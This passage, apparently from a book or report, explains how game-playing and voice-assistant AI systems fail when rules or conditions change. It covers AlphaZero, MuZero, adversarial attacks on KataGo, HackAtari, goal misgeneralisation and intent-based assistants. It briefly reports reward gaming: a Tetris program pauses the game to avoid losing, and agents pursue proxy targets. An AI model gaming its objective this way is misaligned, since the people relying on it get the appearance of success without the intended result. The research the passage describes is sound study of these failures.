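The first term of the loss function penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third discourages very large parameters. Because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, copying it improves the network, and the better network then improves the search. Silver and colleagues report that chess training took nine hours and 44 million games. The trained program played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, and it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

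### Where the rules enter, and why the network fits one game

AlphaZero learned to judge positions instead of relying on handmade judgments like Deep Blue's, but people still gave it the rules. They used the rules to design its inputs and outputs, and its search uses them to find the legal moves, produce the next position and recognise the end of a game. The rules also determine the result of each game, which the network is trained to predict.

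The three games have networks of different shapes:

| Game | Input to the network | Possible moves in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 4,672 |
| Shogi | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 11,259 |
| Go | 17 grids of 19 × 19 | 362 |

A shogi player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The chess network has no input for pieces held in reserve and no output for dropping one. A network also wouldn't transfer to another game just because the sizes matched. Draughts uses an 8 × 8 board too, but if someone entered its pieces as pawns, the chess network would return estimates for a strange chess position.

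Conventional chess and shogi programs relied on knowledge specific to each game. Plaat calls AlphaZero the first to show that one approach could be both general and strong, which is a fair description of its learning algorithm.

### What MuZero learns for itself

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns much of what AlphaZero's search gets from the supplied rules. One part of its network turns the observed position into a hidden state, a set of numbers that need not correspond to a board. A second part predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward from a hidden state and a move. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state. Together they form a world model that the program can search. Training compares these predictions with what happened in recorded games, up to five moves ahead.

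| Where the game's rules matter | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the input and the list of possible moves | People design them | People design them |
| Legal moves in the actual position | The supplied rules | The game software provides them |
| Legal moves later in the search | The supplied rules | Learned |
| The position after a move | The supplied rules | Learned |
| The end of a game within the search | The supplied rules | Learned |
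| The result of an actual game | The supplied rules | The game software provides it |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned predictions in Go remained reliable in searches of up to ten seconds, although it was trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games.

"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true of its search beyond the current position. But its developers still had to fit its input to each game. For chess, they extended the record of past positions from 8 to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

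MuZero could be harder to adapt to a rule change than AlphaZero. A programmer can edit the code that sets the value of stalemate in AlphaZero's search, but in MuZero that value is spread across its parameters, so changing it would ordinarily require new training games. Other programs avoid this problem by taking the written rules of any game within a certain class as input.

### Nine ways to change the rules of chess

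In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to find out how chess would change under nine alternative rules, including a ban on castling, pawns that can move sideways, and stalemate as a win for the player who forces it. They wanted to help game designers, who would otherwise need many people to play a new version for years. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik worked with them and assessed the games.

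They trained a new network from scratch for each rule, with the same settings and a million training steps. They then estimated what each piece was worth by checking how well the difference in piece counts predicted the results of AlphaZero's games against itself. With a pawn always worth 1, some of the results were:

| Rule | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
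| Forcing stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Giving up a knight for two pawns is normally a bad trade, but it is about fair when pawns can move sideways. A network trained on ordinary chess would therefore assign the wrong values to pieces in the new game. The opening moves it favors could also mislead the search. A network trained on a version of chess in which pawns move only one square at a time gave 60% of its first-move probability to four modest moves that together got 13% in ordinary chess.

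These rule changes are small enough that the old network's inputs and outputs would mostly still fit. The list of 4,672 moves already includes moving a piece or pawn one step sideways. Pawns can't legally move that way in ordinary chess, so the network has not learned when such a pawn move is good.

Counting stalemate as a win doesn't change the legal moves, so a programmer could edit the result of stalemate in the search and keep the old network. The program would recognise a winning stalemate whenever its search reached one, but it would still rely on estimates from a game in which stalemate was a draw for positions further away. This might work reasonably well, because Kramnik found that the rule mostly affected certain endgames. Tomašev and colleagues trained every network anew, so their experiments didn't measure how much strength a program would lose with this shortcut.

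Once someone had written a new rule into the software, AlphaZero could retrain quickly. By one estimate, it could simulate the equivalent of decades of human play within a day.

### The rules KataGo takes as inputs

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Much like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself. Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that almost all major reproductions of AlphaZero for Go had a fixed board size and rules. KataGo instead handles several board sizes and sets of rules with a single network.

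Some of the network's inputs describe the rules. One gives the komi, the points (typically 7.5) that the second player receives to compensate for moving second. Two indicate which rule against repeating positions applies, and another indicates whether players may make a move that removes their own stones. The network accepts boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19. Some of its layers average information across the whole board and adjust for board width, so the same parameters can work on every size.

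During training, Wu varied the komi, rules and board size at random, so the network learned how each affects good play. A user can play on a 13 × 13 board with a komi of 5.5 by entering those settings.

This is a grade-two change, because Wu had provided the settings in advance. If two players decided that diagonally adjacent stones should count as connected, the network would have no input for that rule. A programmer could change the rule in KataGo's search, but the network would still evaluate groups by ordinary connections. Training on such games might teach the network the new rule, and the programmer could add an input for switching between the two rules, which would give KataGo one more setting.

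### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

KataGo can also fail under the rules it trained on. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Each attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's parameters.

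Researchers' first attacking program won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, and a game of Go ends when both players pass. The games used computer scoring rules under which a few stray enemy stones can keep a player from scoring an area, even if those stones could not have survived. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

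Another attacker, trained against this protected version, induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker still lost to human amateurs, so a player that beats KataGo won't necessarily beat everyone KataGo can beat.

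One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a newer version, but after further training it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo searched more deeply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first defence was nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and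 a new attacker then trained against KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games won by ring attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
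| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the percentages don't show a trend. KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulations per move, and ten million simulations take over an hour on good home hardware. The attacker that won 81% of games against KataGo with 512 simulations won only 4% against it with 4,096, so more search sometimes helps a great deal.

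Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo 91% of the time without building a ring. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stopped it from capturing one back. These results, which Tseng and colleagues published in June 2024, describe the networks of that time.

### Missing concepts or rare positions

All these games followed the rules of Go, so they don't show what happens when the rules change. The failures are at grade one, a new case of the same task. KataGo's input can represent a ring of stones, and its output includes the moves that would save the ring.

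One explanation is that such positions are rare in self-play. Both sides have the same strength and the same blind spots, so neither learns to build a ring that the other will misjudge. A small amount of training on ring positions was enough to stop an attacker that did not adapt, which supports this explanation.

But someone who understands why a ring of stones is vulnerable shouldn't have to learn about every ring separately. Attackers beat the retrained programs by changing the ring's size or location, or the shape of the stones inside it. Humans found these changes subtle and no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues therefore argue that, even after training on many examples, the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. The attack based on the repetition rule also suggests this, since it worked even though KataGo had an input marking the moves that the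 rule forbade.

KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. But the vision transformer also misjudged rings, so convolutional networks can't be the whole cause. Self-play training remains a possible cause, but these experiments did not test a strong alternative to it.

The networks seem to respond to rings internally. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions had changed those parts. "Missing concept" is therefore too strong if it means that a ring makes no difference inside the network. It is more accurate to say that the mistake survived in the original network because rings are rare, and that later training helped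 it with particular kinds of ring without giving it a reliable general rule.

Much more training might still produce a defence against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine-round experiment. Methods that find weaknesses with less computation could therefore help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches for situations that a game-playing system handles badly and does not need to train an attacker first.

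### Asking a program to lose politely

When AlphaZero plays chess, its objective is the expected result, and its value estimates measure only that. A win in 30 moves counts the same as a win in 130. In the version of chess that lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen when it was already winning. Tomašev and colleagues explain that it had no incentive to win as fast as possible.

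Suppose a parent wants the program to lose to a child without making it obvious. The program has three possible moves, with values of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8, and normally plays the one with the highest value. A programmer could make it choose the lowest, but that might mean leaving its queen open to capture, and most children would notice. Choosing the value closest to zero would at least keep the game level. This change takes a few lines of code and no retraining.

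In AlphaZero, a value near zero describes a position that is level between two players of AlphaZero's strength. When the program plays a child, its search still assumes that the child will reply as AlphaZero would. The program does not estimate which mistakes a child would spot, or how narrow a win would feel convincing.

Prolonging a game requires a different change. A position that wins in five moves and one that wins in fifty can both have values close to 1, so the value is a poor guide to how long the game will last. The programmer could retrain the network with a small reward for every move, but would have to choose its size carefully. At 0.01 a move, 100 extra moves would be worth as much as the difference between a draw and a win, and the program might give up a win to keep playing.

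Designers can offer some of these preferences as settings. Deep Blue's evaluation had a table for "contempt", the chess programmers' term for how strongly a program avoids draws. Designers can also make AlphaZero weaker by limiting its number of simulations. But a weak opponent isn't necessarily a good teacher, because teaching depends on what the learner already understands and will remember, which a chess position doesn't show.

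People do learn from these programs by working out how to use their outputs. Wang and colleagues mention that professional Go players use KataGo to analyse games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses another of KataGo's outputs, its predictions of who will own each point on the board. The researchers try extra moves in a position and use the change in those predictions to measure the position's tension. KataGo had learned to predict ownership because Wu found that this made training more efficient.

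## How game agents trained on the screen fail when the game changes

AlphaZero receives each position in a form that people designed for one board game. DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind described in 2015, receives only the screen image and the score, and it acts through the joystick and fire button. The same design learned to play dozens of games for the Atari 2600 home console. A recoloured or simplified version of a game uses the same kinds of input and action, so if a trained agent fails on it, the fault must lie in what the agent learned.

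### Learning from pixels and score

DQN's network takes the last four images, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and returns a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a*, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes *a* in state *s* and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually chooses the action with the highest number, but sometimes chooses a random one to explore.

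Q-learning corrects these estimates after every step. If the agent took action *a* in state *s*, received reward *r* and arrived in state *s′*, the update is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*, and *α* sets the size of the correction. Suppose an agent playing Pong, a simple form of table tennis, values "up" at 0.50. It moves up, nobody scores, and its best action in the next state has a value of 0.80. With *γ* at 0.99 and *α* at 0.1, the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.792 − 0.50), or about 0.53. When the agent wins a point, the update first raises the value of the last move, and later updates pass the increase back to earlier ones.

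A table of values would need an entry for every possible screen, so DQN adjusts the parameters *θ* of a neural network to reduce

(*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*; *θ*⁻) − *Q*(*s*, *a*; *θ*))²

Here *θ*⁻ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The program also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive images are nearly identical.

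This formula does not distinguish the point of the game from a cue that happens to accompany success. Pong's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is almost always at the same height as the ball. An agent can therefore score about as well by following the opponent's paddle as by following the ball, and training does not favour the ball.

Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes shortcuts in image recognition, language processing and reinforcement learning. One of its examples, a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, is a little different from the Pong shortcut, which fails only when the opponent changes. Pausing fully satisfied the Tetris program's objective.

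### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reported an early sign of this problem in the researchers' own version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. The researchers considered these agents unsuitable for playing against people. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) identified the shortcut in Atari's own Pong.

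In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a changed version of Pong. Their program read the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory to tell when the ball was heading for the agent. It then held the opponent still until the agent hit the ball, by repeatedly overwriting the opponent's position with its previous one. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. DQN's typical score fell from 19 in the original game to −15 in the changed one.

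Maps of which pixels influence the agent's decisions would not have revealed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent attends to everything relevant. Giving the agent a list of objects instead of pixels does not necessarily help either. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that the two heights are just as strongly correlated in the list.

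Pong agents can also depend on a weakness in their opponent. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that after a few million training steps DQN perfects a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen, which the built-in opponent can't return. This is a sensible way to beat that opponent, but a better player might return the shot.

### The HackAtari study

The Pong test belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so Blüml and colleagues made the changes by overwriting memory while a game runs. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, since an agent may do worse on a harder game only because it is harder.

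The study tested six algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games, according to its appendix; the main text also gives the number of variations as 30. Three of the algorithms were DQN and its descendants i-DQN and MDQN. C51 predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of an average, but was available for only 12 games. PPO adjusts a policy directly, and IMPALA does so with many copies of the game running in parallel and a more complex network. Every agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play. The test was zero-shot, so no agent could learn from the changed game.

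For comparison, 160 people completed an online study, and the researchers kept the results of 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (The number 134 appears at one point in the main text.) Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and one variation of it for another 15.

Some of the typical scores, before and after the change, were:

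| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
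| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse at Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and clearly worse at Ms. Pac-Man, although the agents lost a larger share of their scores there. All six algorithms did worse on average across the full set of variations.

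To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated

change = [(*M′* − *R′*) − (*M* − *R*)] / |*M* − *R*|

where *M* and *M′* are a player's scores on the original and changed games, and *R* and *R′* are the scores of a program that presses buttons at random. A result of −100% means the player now does no better than random. By this measure IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Yet its average over the wider set of variations stayed above the level of professional game testers. Both can be true because IMPALA had so much to lose. In Breakout the colour change cost it three quarters of its score, but the remaining 76 points are still more than twice the professional's 30.5.

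Agents fail erratically in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a ten-lane road. Stopping the cars makes the crossing trivial, and people's scores doubled. DQN and i-DQN scored zero, possibly because they had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, and the stopped cars never did. IMPALA coped well, but when the cars were stopped in a different arrangement, it fell to 11, while PPO and MDQN reached 39 and 40, better than on the original game. Testing only one arrangement would have given the wrong idea of which algorithm adapts.

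The percentages also make the human players look somewhat better than they were. In Pong and Boxing they had barely learned to play, so their scores had little room to fall, and DQN's score after its collapse was close to theirs. The results for Frostbite and Kangaroo are stronger evidence, because people did about five times as well on the easier versions while the agents' scores dropped to almost nothing. But the groups were small, with about eight people per game, and the 95% confidence interval for Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

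People always played the variation last, so extra practice may explain some of their improvement. They may also have had a hint, because the study's sample instruction page for Freeway says that all cars are stopped. However, the researchers also asked participants to identify the change.

Some of the variations change the rewards as well as the difficulty. Blüml and colleagues say that agents playing Kangaroo prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the baby kangaroo. Fighting earned points in the original game, so removing the monkeys took away both a danger and a source of reward. On the scale used earlier, that is closer to a grade-three change, whereas recolouring a boxer is grade one.

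Research from largely the same group supports the main finding. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote Atari games from scratch so that the rules can be edited directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again performed worse under most modifications, including simplifications and changes of appearance. The researchers acknowledge that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes the comparison ambiguous.

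### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

One remedy for an agent that fails when a boxer changes colour is to remove colour from its input. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that receive information about objects, such as their positions or shapes on a blank background. An agent given plain shapes scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of boxer, and kept nearly all its score in the recoloured Breakout. In the changed Pong it still won, by 12 points instead of 19.

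Its score fell to zero in Freeway when the cars were stopped and in Kangaroo when the dangers were removed. The most robust object-based agents were SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, or flow charts of yes-or-no questions. They lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games, but still failed on many gameplay changes.

How the designers describe the objects matters a great deal. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that receive each object's position on the screen with agents that receive its position relative to the player. In the game Asterix, the player collects cauldrons on several platforms. With screen coordinates, a cauldron five pixels to the player's right produces a different input on each platform, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each. Relative coordinates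 subtract the player's position *p* from the object's position *q*. If the whole scene moves by *b*, the result stays the same:

(*q* + *b*) − (*p* + *b*) = *q* − *p*

When the whole scene shifted, an agent using pixels lost 88% of its performance. A network using screen coordinates lost 50%, while the same network using relative coordinates lost about 1%. On a selection of HackAtari variations, relative coordinates reduced the network's performance loss from 30% to 4%.

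The pixel agent lost only 7% on the same variations, far less than the collapses in the earlier study would suggest. The two studies used different games and measures, and the agents in the later one had trained on a fifth as many frames. The size of the loss therefore probably depends heavily on which variations are tested and how the agents are trained, so no single percentage describes how brittle these agents are.

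Relative coordinates also work only if someone picks a suitable reference object. In a simple game of tag, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode with positions measured from itself, but only 0.7 times with positions measured from an irrelevant moving object. The designers had built in the knowledge that positions should be measured from the player.

### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong target

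An agent can also stay skilful when the game changes but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent acts incompetently in a new situation.

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but it often missed the coin. They counted a run as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end.

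The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, much as the ball and the opponent's paddle gave the same information in Pong. The agent still got the coin sometimes, because a coin often lies on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, and a normally trained agent did only 3.63% better. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come just from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

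Researchers can't tell from a low score alone which of the two kinds of failure occurred, so they also need to measure how well the agent achieves the suspected wrong target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in three small maze games, including one where a mouse looks for cheese. Agents that scored poorly on levels that separated the real target from the wrong one did well at reaching the wrong one, so they had kept much of their skill.

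The HackAtari scores alone don't show which kind of failure occurred. An agent that follows the wrong paddle in Pong may have the right target but rely on a bad cue for where the ball is. A better world model could help an agent that misjudges where the ball will go, but it could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because an agent with the wrong target would plan more competently towards it.

### People's experience, retraining and varied training

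In fairness to these agents, people bring years of experience to an Atari game. Anyone who has crossed a road knows what a stationary car means, whereas the agent has seen only Freeway. People's advantage also shows when they learn new games. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites a 2017 finding that people learn Atari games orders of magnitude faster than deep reinforcement learning, even when both end up playing equally well. In *Language and Experience* (2025), players had ten lives to learn each of ten unfamiliar games. The median person solved nine, while a variant of DQN didn't solve a single level.

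People vary in how well they do this. In one of those games, which required testing combinations of objects systematically, 40% of participants solved fewer than two levels. In *Reason to Play* (2026), people solved 75% of the levels they attempted in unfamiliar games, ranging from 49% in one game to 93% in another. Researchers now also test newer AI systems on unfamiliar games, for example in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

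Human players' years of experience explain much of the gap between them and the trained agent, so HackAtari is a poor test of whether people have a better learning algorithm. But that explanation doesn't make the agent any more useful to someone who wants to run it in a changed game.

A second reply is that the test was unfair because it allowed no retraining. People had 15 minutes with the changed game and could learn as they played, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) argues for measuring how quickly a system learns to play well with limited experience. It also recommends continually generating new games, since a game is no longer new to a system that has practised it.

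Retraining has become fast. With JAXtari, an agent can learn from 100 million steps of pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor, and Delfosse and colleagues say that adapting an agent sometimes takes only minutes. But 100 million steps equal about 77 days of ordinary play, so retraining this quickly requires a fast simulator of the changed game, and someone must first notice that the agent is failing.

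Continued learning can help even without a reward. In the 2023 CoinRun study, an agent called ACE kept learning on the test levels without any signal that it had succeeded. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

The most promising reply is that varied training prevents many of these failures. The 2021 researchers trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its levels. Agents ignored the coin less often when it had been placed randomly in more of their training levels. Modest variation can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found them anywhere in the level.

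The 2025 work on maze games is about finding better ways to choose training levels. Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, and minimax regret means making the largest such gap as small as possible. The training mix can also include too many unusual levels. In a game with keys and chests, agents that trained only on unusual levels did worse on ordinary ones.

Delfosse and colleagues propose varying the rules and appearance of Atari games during training. Their software makes this easy, but they haven't yet tested whether such training works. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could overfit to HackAtari's published variations, though they believe that if an agent trained only on the original game passed enough of them, it would probably have learned the intended task.

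Varying the training levels helps only if it separates the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it. The standard agent in the 2023 study had trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels with different obstacles and layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training on another million such levels would still have rewarded the agent equally for pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

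## How phone assistants map speech to a fixed list of commands

Until language models took over much of the work, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant matched speech to a fixed list of commands, much as an Atari agent chooses from a short list of joystick actions whatever appears on the screen. Designers wrote the commands, called intents, and gave each one slots, which are blanks for details such as a time or a name. The software picked an intent and filled in its slots. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this design to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. The design came into wide commercial use around 2010, in Siri and other assistants.

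### From "wake me at seven" to an alarm

Suppose at ten in the evening someone says "Hey Siri, wake me at seven". The probabilities in this table are made up, but the steps are standard.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Wake word | "Hey Siri" 0.98, so the phone processes what follows |
| Speech recognition | "wake me at seven" 0.92, "wake me at eleven" 0.06, anything else 0.02 |
| Intent classification | Set alarm 0.95, create reminder 0.03, all other intents 0.02 |
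| Slot filling | "seven" belongs in the TIME slot, 0.97 |
| Dialogue state | Set alarm, TIME = 07:00 tomorrow, nothing missing |
| Execution | The clock app creates the alarm |
| Spoken reply | "Alarm set for 7 a.m." |

A very small speech recogniser runs all the time and listens only for the wake word. According to Apple's *Hey Siri*, a neural network turns the sound at each instant into probabilities for different speech sounds, and the software combines these over time into a score for the whole phrase. In a later version Apple describes, the network distinguishes 23 states: three for each of seven speech sounds, one for silence and one for background noise. If the score is high enough, a larger model checks the recording, and another compares the voice with the owner's. Without such checks, "seriously" or "cereal" might wake the phone.

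Speech recognition turns the rest of the sound into text and keeps several competing transcripts. Background noise tends to produce more of these than a real request does, so Apple also uses them to catch false alarms.

The simplest intent classifier is a handwritten rule, which might treat any sentence containing "wake me", "set an alarm" or "get me up" as a request for an alarm. Most systems instead use a classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled with the right intent. Slot filling labels each word as the beginning of a slot, the continuation of one, or neither. MASSIVE, a collection of assistant requests in 51 languages, uses 60 intents and 55 slots. In a Spanish example from *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (2022), "nueve de la mañana" (nine in the morning) fills the TIME slot of an alarm request and "viernes" (Friday)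 fills the DATE slot. Other code then converts such words into a standard form, so "seven" becomes 07:00 on a particular date.

The dialogue state is the software's record of the intent and the slots filled so far. If the person had said only "wake me up", the TIME slot would be empty, and the assistant would ask for the time with a prewritten question. The software uses the record to connect the answer, "seven", to the alarm.

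Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme that uses three confidence thresholds to decide how an assistant responds to a request. Below the lowest threshold, the assistant says it didn't understand. Between the first and second, it asks the person to confirm the request. Between the second and third, it repeats the detail in its reply without asking, and above the third it doesn't confirm at all. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, the transcript in the table would fall into the third band, so the reply repeats the alarm time, "7 a.m.", which would let the person notice if the phone had set it for eleven instead. Correcting a mistake can be harder than making the original request, because frustrated people speak louder or exaggerate their pitch, and speech recognisers handle that badly.

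The clock app receives a structured request containing an intent and a time, not the sentence the user spoke. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, an account of how Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers, compare the intent to a function in a program and the slots, such as the time, to its parameters.

### "Wake me an hour before my first meeting"

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant to set an alarm for an hour before their first meeting, which is at 9:30. The meeting time is in the calendar, and the clock app can set an alarm for 8:30. But the request fails if the assistant has no intent, or predefined command, for setting an alarm based on a calendar event.

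Speech recognition can get every word right, and the intent classifier will probably still choose "set alarm", perhaps with a probability of 0.85, and give 0.10 to "read calendar" because of the word "meeting". The first problem occurs in slot filling, because the TIME slot needs a time and the sentence doesn't contain one. If the software leaves the slot empty, the assistant asks "What time?" If it fills the slot with "an hour before my first meeting", the code that converts words into times can't process the phrase. If it picks out only "an hour", the phone may set an alarm for eleven that evening. This last outcome is the worst because every later step works normally, much as MYCIN accepted the cholera entry and returned ordinary-looking advice.

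The person can get around this by asking when the first meeting is, subtracting an hour and saying "wake me at half past eight". This works, but the person, not the assistant, has worked out the alarm time from the meeting time. If a colleague later moves the meeting to nine, the alarm will stay at 8:30, because the clock app received only a time.

Using the calendar to set an alarm is a grade-four change for this assistant. A programmer could add an intent called "set alarm before event", with slots for the interval and the event. Its code would look up the event, subtract the interval and send the result to the clock app. The request and "half an hour before my dentist appointment" would then both be ordinary new cases, at grade one. "An hour before sunrise" would still fail, because sunrise isn't in the calendar.

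### How developers lengthened the list

Apple and Amazon gave outside developers different ways to add commands. With SiriKit, Apple defined the intents itself and grouped them into domains. *System intents* lists seven: calls, fitness, lists and notes, media, messaging, payments and vehicles. Siri controlled the conversation, and the app supplied the data to complete the request. A messaging app could therefore accept "send a message" without its developer writing any speech software. The list has no domain for alarms or calendars, so an outside alarm app couldn't use a system intent to handle "wake me at seven".

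Developers could write their own intents for tasks outside these domains. Apple's *Custom intents* gives the example of checking when high tide is. Users could also trigger a frequent action by speaking a simple phrase, which Apple called a shortcut. Apple's *App schema domains* explains that, with the newer App Intents framework, Apple likewise encourages developers to use its definitions to declare what their apps can do.

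Amazon let developers define intents themselves. Requests for new voice features had far outpaced what Alexa's language experts could handle, so Amazon built a kit that let people without that expertise write "skills", Alexa's equivalent of apps. A developer lists the intents, their slots and some sample phrases for each intent. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* suggests phrases for a trip-planning intent, such as "i want to visit portland" and "i'm driving to portland to go hiking". The developer then marks "portland" as a slot so that other cities work too. By November 2017 there were over 25,000 skills, and Google and Microsoft had launched similar kits.

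Amazon kept Alexa's skills separate so that a badly made one couldn't degrade the rest of the system. Users couldn't reach Alexa's own functions while a skill was running, so someone using a third-party calendar skill had to leave it before setting an alarm. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this separation made skills harder to reach and the interaction less natural.

### Why nobody can write an intent for every combination

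Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* sets a limit of 250 intents per skill. Even without a limit, a list of combinations would soon become unmanageable. MASSIVE's 60 intents can form 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs and 205,320 sequences of three. Most would be useless, but if one in a hundred were useful, there would still be about 35 pairs and 2,000 sequences of three to cover. At 100 sample phrases each, that would require more than 200,000 phrases. Doubling the list to 120 intents would produce about four times as many pairs and eight times as many sequences of three.

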